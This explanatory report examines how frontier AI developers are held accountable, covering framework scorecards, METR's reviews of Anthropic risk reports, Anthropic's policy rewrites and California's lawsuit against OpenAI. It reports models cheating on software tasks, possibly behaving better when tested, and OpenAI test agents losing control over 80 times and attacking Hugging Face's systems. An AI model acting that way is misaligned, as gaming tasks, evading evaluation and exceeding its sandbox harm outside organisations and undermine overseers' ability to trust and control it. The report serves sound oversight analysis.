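Banks offer a closer comparison for severe risks, because a failing bank hurts people who never dealt with it. Supervisors ask how hard it would be for others to take over a bank's services, and they could ask the same about a developer. Anthropic's suspension in June was an unplanned test of how hard a developer's services are to replace. A supervisor could find out which hospitals, banks and agencies lost services they couldn't replace during those weeks, and ask the company to plan for the next interruption.

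However, such dependence is hard to identify in advance. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of globally systemic banks when it collapsed in March 2023, and American regulators had exempted it from some of their strictest rules. Within days they declared that its failure threatened the wider system, and they protected all its depositors. Tests based on reach or interconnection would both have missed the models that attacked Hugging Face, which had no public users and no customers who depended on them. Reach and interconnection are good reasons to add duties for a developer's public products, but addressing catastrophic risk still requires a test of what the model can do.

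### Do companies owe an account only to owners and the law?

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman made the classic case against such added duties. He argued that managers work for the shareholders and should earn them as much money as possible while obeying the rules of society. In his view, a manager who spends company money on public goals is in effect taxing people without having been elected. Supporters of accountability can't dismiss this objection, because it is about accountability. If Anthropic's executives decide which military uses of AI are acceptable, voters may fairly ask who chose those executives.

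Shareholders are poor guardians of other people's interests, though. Grant and Keohane argue that there is little reason to think they will object to behaviour that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. This objection applies poorly to OpenAI, because its founding mission and the conditions of its restructuring require directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters.

The law is a stronger safeguard, and in the long run the best answer to Friedman is to make outside accountability a legal requirement. But the law lags behind the technology, and developers help to write it. A company cannot consistently draft a weak rule, lobby for it and then claim that it owes nothing more than compliance. Accountability also does not always need a statute. Grant and Keohane mention Nike, which came under pressure in the 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, although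 it had not necessarily broken any law. Critics held it to a standard that the public already shared. Safety frameworks make it easier to hold developers to a standard, because the developers have written the standards down themselves.

Friedman's objection succeeds against the stronger claim that a company must do whatever its critics want. But a company that explains its decisions is still free to make them, subject to the law.

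### Can a developer have too many forums?

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separates five things that people mean by the word:

- transparency, or revealing the facts
- liability, or facing consequences
- controllability, or doing what a superior wants
- responsibility, or following rules
- responsiveness, or meeting the public's needs and demands

An organisation that tries to meet conflicting expectations may meet none of them and do its job badly, a condition Koppell calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". Koppell's example is ICANN, whose leaders struggled in its first four years because people expected incompatible things of it.

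Frontier developers have similar trouble. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its models, which is a demand for controllability. California wants the company to follow its published framework, which is a demand for responsibility. Coxon's readers and the campaigners want a slower pace, which is a demand for responsiveness. No policy could satisfy all of them. A company can also exploit these differences by meeting the easiest demand and citing the result in response to the others. OpenAI's reply to California's lawsuit pointed to the independent reports it had published. Those reports are useful evidence, but they were not written to answer the state's question of whether OpenAI misled people.

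ICANN is only one case, and an unusual one, because it was a new body with a worldwide task and no clear superior. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* treats the contradictions as depending on an organisation's power, design and public prominence, which suggests that better design could reduce them. Most forums only ask questions, and a developer can answer METR, a state attorney general and a shareholder without contradiction. Conflict arises when several bodies can give orders. A sensible arrangement would let many outsiders question a developer but let only a few give it orders, with a settled ranking among those few.

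Anthropic's draft bill is one version of that arrangement. It would let only one department and one federal court suspend a model, which would spare developers from contradictory orders. But if that department were hostile to a company, too close to it or merely slow, no state could step in, and a great deal would depend on one presidential appointee.

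## What have outside checks of safety frameworks found?

A department with the power to suspend a model would need evidence about the company that built it. So far, some outsiders have scored or compared the frameworks that companies publish, and METR has looked at what a few of those companies do in practice.

### What companies promise in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks that METR had counted by the end of 2025. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage risks from AI.

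One assessment scores frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to risk in each area, for instance as a number of deaths.

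A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject and 100% if the framework leaves little room for improvement. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the passage behind any score they dispute.

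Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored lowest with 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because an outsider can't tell from a word such as "severe" how much risk would be too much.

The scores for external audit varied far more:

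- G42 got 90% for promising yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, and outside advice on its assessments.
- Anthropic got 75% for promising a review about once a year, limited to whether it follows its procedures.
- OpenAI got 50% for outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards. It did not promise an audit of whether it follows the framework.
- Cohere got 25% for having outsiders try to break into its systems.
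- Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI got 10% for saying little more than that outside expertise can be useful.

All twelve companies scored zero on a related criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The framework promises yearly audits, and any scorer using these criteria would have to credit that. But people who helped write a framework probably included what they would later look for. G42 also builds less capable models than the leading developers do. Stelling and colleagues note that companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they give is that such companies face less pressure to act on what they promise.

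The scores also age quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy of May 2025, which it replaced nine months later.

### An expert panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. Its summer edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and plans for controlling far more powerful AI. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best.

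Each panellist decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the panellists' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the panellists agreed or were badly split.

| Developer | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | External audit, Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks, Future of Life Institute | Governance and accountability, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute (previous edition) |
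|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | B- | B | C+ (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C+ | C | C (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | C | C- | C (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | C- | D+ | D+ (D) |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | D | F | F (D) |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, only Meta's overall grade has risen. Three companies kept their grades, while OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai received lower ones. OpenAI's drop may mean very little, because its average was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute still gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but lists it as a C in its table.

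The panel complained that companies' frameworks rarely quantify their thresholds and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Four of the nine companies had no framework.

Three of the four indicators behind the accountability grade concern whistleblowing, and the other concerns the company's legal structure. Anthropic's B therefore has almost no bearing on whether outsiders can check how the company applies its framework. The panel addressed that question under risk assessment, where no company scored above a C+, and found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

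The institute, which is itself a campaigning organization, chose both the panel and the evidence. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates for AI regulation. The companies' rankings are probably more reliable than their grades, because there is no agreed standard for what a B in AI safety should require.

The Index does not independently confirm SaferAI's ranking, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, although the panel did its own grading. The Index and SaferAI still disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Their scoring involves too much judgement for a one-point difference to matter.

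METR's comparison of the same twelve frameworks avoids that problem by recording which of nine elements each document contains instead of scoring them. Eleven frameworks describe how the company will protect model weights from theft, nine specify when or how often it will test its models, and seven address how to draw out a model's full abilities. Another researcher could repeat this count and get nearly the same result. But because METR counts stated intentions, G42 and xAI both get credit for accountability, although their scores for external audit were 90% and 10%.

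### Reviews from inside

METR wrote nearly all the published reviews by outsiders with inside access, and most of them concern Anthropic. In its fuller reviews, METR rates each major claim on whether the evidence is clear, whether the reasoning holds up and whether METR agrees.

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed.

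In March 2026, METR reached the same verdict on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, with more reservations. Anthropic had described eight ways the model might do such damage, from planting flaws in code to misleading governments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed outright with Anthropic about five of them and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's central claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions during testing.

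The reviewers' main worry was that a model may notice it is being tested and behave better. They had also seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, it cheated in more than 10% of attempts. The reviewers said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is reasonable evidence for a review, but no company could have that evidence before deciding to release a model.

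METR's next review, in May, went further into the evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and had based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with it:

- The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every respondent had privately thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked just as reassuring.
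- The survey asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.
- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and nobody else.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who said no.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record in public use. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

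Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report got two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made no redactions and changed no conclusions at Anthropic's request. thezvi sums up the result as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

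The other review, published on 5 November, was far more substantial. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" how much research was speeding up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the review, went further, saying in a comment reprinted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

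Anthropic's disputed reading matters more than a faulty survey, because a framework's thresholds determine when a company should do more. METR could dispute that reading only because it had spent about eleven weeks with the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

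Outsiders can't check much of the argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because of Anthropic's redactions. The reviewers also used staff polls, in which people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal. METR had been sceptical of such self-reports in May, and this estimate deserves the same scepticism. The 1.9 figure doesn't depend on self-reports because it comes from benchmark scores.

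METR also assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. The four companies took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered only this risk and a single month.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Scoring framework documents rewards good writing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group because the framework describes the group's duties well, but the score doesn't reflect whether OpenAI's leaders listen to the group. The researchers acknowledge this problem, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had led people to expect. Conversely, a company with careful staff and a vague framework would get a lower score than its conduct deserves.

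Document scores have the important advantage of not requiring anyone's permission. SaferAI could cover twelve companies at once, including several that have never given a reviewer access, and can apply the same criteria again next year.

A reviewer with inside access can learn that a survey miscounted an answer, or that a threshold may have been crossed without an announcement, but sees only the parts of the company under review. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Scoring a document could not have revealed this, and METR's published reviews didn't either, because they covered sabotage and automated research, while METR left the chapters on chemical and biological weapons to others.

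Inside reviews also depend on an invitation. In the version of its policy that it adopted in February, Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full outside review (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic arranged the METR reviews anyway. A company with more to hide could have declined without lowering its framework's score.

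The two methods can therefore give very different impressions of one company. Anthropic leads both rankings, but it also has the longest public list of faults in its safety arguments. It has let reviewers look for these faults, so comparing companies by the number of published criticisms would penalise the most open developer.

### Have the checks changed anything?

There is little evidence that scores have changed what companies do. Four of the eight companies in both of the last two editions of the Index got worse scores in the later one. Meta improved, but the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Stelling and colleagues followed two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI, as they rewrote their frameworks, and both weakened some of their commitments. xAI also failed for the first time to return the institute's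 survey, which suggests that a bad grade can make a company less cooperative.

Inside reviews have had clearer effects, mostly on documents. Anthropic revised its sabotage report within three weeks of receiving METR's questions and criticisms, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones as a result. After the May review, METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey. These corrections gave readers a more accurate picture but didn't change a safeguard or delay a model.

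A few changes go beyond the text of the frameworks. METR said in March that it wanted to end Anthropic's power to veto its reviews, and by mid-October Anthropic had agreed to this for embedded evaluators. OpenAI has extended monitoring of its own AI agents since METR found gaps in it, as METR reported in October 2026.

After the November review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report on how well the company was following its Responsible Scaling Policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Later that month, Amodei delayed the training of the company's next model. METR's findings may have strengthened his case for a slowdown, but he had been calling for one since September, so the timing doesn't show that they caused the delay.

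All of METR's reviews of Anthropic came out too late to stop a public release. In the November review, METR assessed Anthropic's models as they stood almost four months before publication, and Anthropic had trained newer ones in the meantime.

### The companies' objections

No developer seems to have published a direct reply to SaferAI's scores, so readers have to infer developers' objections from how they defend their frameworks. Five of the nine companies in the Index evidently care about their grades, since they answered the institute's survey.

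Amodei defends the flexibility of Anthropic's rewritten policy as necessary. He argues that a company can't yet specify the right safeguard for an ability no model has, and that a firm promise may commit it to the wrong one. By that argument, a scoring system that marks companies down for writing "may" penalizes them for being honest about uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument. On some criteria they give credit for outside audits, because an auditor can check how a company uses its discretion. A developer can therefore keep room for judgement and still be accountable if it lets outsiders examine that judgement.

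Comparing AI companies with aviation or nuclear power may also seem unfair, since those industries had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They also calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. This is good evidence that companies could promise more than they do, but weaker evidence that they could keep those promises, because no company has tried to do all of these things at once.

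Cohere could make a more specific complaint. Its framework leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because, Cohere argues, research on how likely these dangers are is still immature. It is one of the few companies to give a reason for leaving something out, yet it scored no more than 10% for its justification. The reason may be a poor one, but readers would have to judge the argument to decide that, and a percentage doesn't help them do so.

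Companies can also say that they do more in private than they write down. That may well be true, and Stelling and colleagues concede that their method would miss unpublished work. But outsiders have to take the company's word for it, and the company could settle the matter by publishing more or letting in an auditor.

Anthropic has a better reply to the complaint about redactions. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. Both reasons are plausible, and the commercial one would apply even without the safety one. A second reviewer could read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing it to competitors.

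## What happens when a developer breaks or rewrites its framework?

A second reviewer could confirm METR's reading of the redacted evidence, but neither reviewer could make Anthropic act on it. When a developer misses or changes a commitment, the consequences depend on who objects, what they can prove and whether they can penalize the developer.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It called the release experimental, but anyone could use it. Google published nothing about the model's safety tests until 16 April, when it posted a six-page model card, which summarizes a model's abilities and risks. A longer report followed at the end of April. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* listed the delay among several signs that leading developers were cutting corners.

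By signing the Seoul commitments, Google promised to be open about how it assessed risks and to explain any part that outsiders played. In an open letter on 29 August, organised by PauseAI UK, a group that wants to halt frontier development, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise. They asked it to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to set deadlines for its safety reports, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work.

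Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. It had said in the spring that it would publish full documentation once the model left its experimental phase. Nobody disputed the dates, only whether an experimental release counts as a release. The Seoul text sets no deadline that could settle that question.

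The parliamentarians could not invoke any British law, and Google faced no penalty. But when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card the same day. The criticism may have helped prompt this, but Google also had its own reasons to avoid a second embarrassment.

California's SB 53 now requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, with an exception for sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it. A developer could try to claim that exception for an experimental release, but it would struggle if the model were already in an app that millions of people could open.

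### OpenAI and an ambiguous sentence

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For models with that rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without claiming to have those safeguards in place. In the accompanying safety report, it interpreted the requirement as covering only models that can also work on their own for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. It acknowledged that the requirement's wording was ambiguous.

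Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. No public enforcement action followed.

The Midas Project needed no inside information, because OpenAI had published both the rule and its reason for not applying it. But a prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's reading was unreasonable, and OpenAI could point out that it had disclosed that reading. The case would also depend on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had judged from indirect evidence.

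SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the dispute by editing the sentence a week earlier. Instead, it kept the strict wording after it had begun to interpret it more loosely, which left it exposed under the law.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

Anthropic has publicly and extensively rewritten its safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first from any developer. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In version 2, effective October 2024, Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

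Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how it grew. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, a footnote made the central commitment conditional on what rivals did, by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

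Anthropic had also dropped smaller promises. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it gave this up in version 2.1 of its framework, on 31 March 2025. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

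Obsolete reported that Anthropic did not plainly flag in its main version history that it had dropped its ASL-4 promise, though readers could see the change in a marked-up copy of the policy. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, saying the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is a real procedure, but the board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance.

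Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced the whole policy.

| Subject | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Stop training and release, unless the exception for competitors applies | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if every rival near the frontier has strong safeguards |
| Future safeguards | Outlined for two capability levels ahead | Outlined for the next level only |
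| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A company commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated research | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no company commitment to write such a case |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
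| Goals | No public list | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are not binding |
| Outside review | Expert input; a yearly check on procedures | The yearly check, plus a full review of a Risk Report in some circumstances |

Anthropic's surviving duties to delay are narrow. Its duty as the leader applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model. Its duty to match competitors' safeguards applies only if it has strong evidence about those of every competitor that will soon have such a model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either duty applies. In a close race among secretive companies, neither is likely to have much effect.

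### The defence and its critics

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in his own name on the same day and added an argument about incentives. He argued that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to halt, possibly for years, because he saw no other way to meet that threshold's security standard. This put pressure on everyone assessing a model to find that it had not crossed. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgment, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

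Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected developers to spend a long time unable to show either, and a company that halted on its own during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm. In his experience, the policy worked best when it set demanding goals that the company could reach, such as making Claude hard to trick into helping with biological weapons. That goal got busy teams across the company to cooperate, while the ASL-4 goals were too remote to motivate anyone.

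Karnofsky conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. This concession matters more than the footnote because employees, customers and legislators who relied on the promise were relying on an impression that the company had failed to correct.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception when the time came, which would reward it for arguing that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also point out that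 Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Williams and Freund's objections are still substantial. A company that releases a model after promising to pause invites scrutiny and perhaps government action, while a Risk Report admitting high risk would draw much less attention. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their commitments as it did, without adding the reports. And if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should lobby harder for regulation than Williams and Freund had seen it do.

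Anthropic could also have made stronger commitments without giving up much. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring a board vote before releasing any model above a set capability level. Competitors' behaviour is no reason to avoid either commitment.

Anthropic lost trust over the rewrite but faced no formal penalty, because the rewritten document was its voluntary policy, not the framework it had written for SB 53. In November, the Center for AI Safety's statement against the company still listed the dropped pause commitment among its accusations.

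### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Outsiders did get some changes to the text. According to Anthropic, readers had noticed unclear wording in version 3.0, and version 3.1 of 2 April clarified that the company was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic now promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 had only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about the reviewers. The change was the most important gain for outside accountability because, without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

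Whether a model is highly capable depends on the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic has revised repeatedly:

- In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, and that doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough.
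- In version 3.4, of 8 July, it added that a steady overall pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

Anthropic says it made the July change because a steady trend may continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That distinction is sensible for forecasting. But a company whose models did most of its research could stay below the threshold because progress from other sources was declining, and it would then not have to do a full review. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR measured from a different baseline, but its figure is close enough to a doubling that the threshold's wording can decide whether a full review is required.

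The May update, version 3.3, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and required Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction. The Trust can now send a report to reviewers, but Anthropic only has to consult the Trust before changing a threshold.

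### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number at about 700. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and says the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one.

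Five months earlier, the Midas Project had complained that OpenAI was using a model skilled at hacking without the internal safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. The July models were different, and nobody has shown that those safeguards would have stopped them. Still, the Midas Project was right to worry about what a model might do inside the company, which most people following the release of a coding tool would have considered a technicality.

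OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and quicker intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times. It paused part of its training and tightened its monitoring before any official ordered it to. The attack, and the embarrassment of hearing about it from the victim, probably did more to change the company's practices that summer than any law.

Officials moved more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry, fifteen states besides California told OpenAI to preserve its records, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. During that investigation, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks on other organisations. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to *California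 kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws much older than frontier AI.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To win on deception, he generally needs to show that the statements were likely to mislead people. He doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone or that any particular customer lost money.

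The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. Its allegation that the attack was foreseeable also supports this claim. OpenAI could answer that intrusions into a few organisations' computers, however serious, are wrongs to those organisations and not to the public.

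Bonta sued under older laws, which let a judge change how a company works, rather than under SB 53 itself, whose enforcement clause offers only a fine. He wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return any money it obtained unfairly and pay $2,500 per violation.

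The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents, charged to both defendants, would come to $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message, or each person who received one, as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A judge who counted every Californian who had read OpenAI's assurances could reach a sum far larger than SB 53's $1 million.

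OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out has some basis, since Anthropic and Google have also disclosed break-ins during their tests. Those disclosures are a fair argument for industry-wide rules, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls. They could even hurt the company, because a problem shared across laboratories is easier to foresee, though a court would want to know what OpenAI knew before July.

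The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). But the state points to a June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal.

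If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will have to hand over documents and its staff may have to testify. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit's two main benefits could be this fuller account of what happened and a court order to improve safeguards. A settlement could end the case before much of this evidence became public.

By early December no court had ruled on any of the claims. Bonta repeated his accusations in a 22 November newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

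### How fast each kind of pressure works

| Pressure | Speed | What the objector needs | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days for the Midas Project; five months for the British letter | Published dates or texts that don't match | Replies, and some clearer wording |
| Resignation | A day to make news | An insider's credibility, but no specific breach | Enormous attention, and public agreement from Amodei |
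| Investigation | About two months after OpenAI's disclosure | Reason to suspect a violation, and legal power to demand records | The admission of more than 80 incidents |
| Litigation | Four months to file; probably years to finish | Evidence that satisfies a judge | No ruling |

Publicity works quickly because it requires little proof. Anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its report. For the same reason, publicity rarely reveals more than a company has chosen to publish. The company can also respond with a single statement and wait for coverage to fade.

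Although Coxon revealed no documents and alleged no breach, readers had reason to believe him because he gave up a job to make his point. A company can hardly rebut a resignation like this, but nobody can base a penalty on it either.

Investigators can demand information a company would prefer to keep private, though they may spend months arguing over redactions. Courts take even longer. A public nuisance case by California counties and cities over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Frontier developers, meanwhile, replace their best models several times a year. OpenAI released Astra 44 days after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, and Bonta sued more than ten weeks after the release. Even if the state won completely, the ruling would probably come too late to affect any model now on sale, though an order about testing practices would bind OpenAI's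 later models.

Slow methods of accountability, such as Bonta's complaint, depend on quicker ones. The complaint draws on OpenAI's public statements, press reports and a warning by current and former employees about an irreversible loss of control. It would have been weaker if staff had stayed silent and OpenAI had published less. Companies that expect an investigation therefore have a reason to publish less.

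### Does punishment teach companies to promise less?

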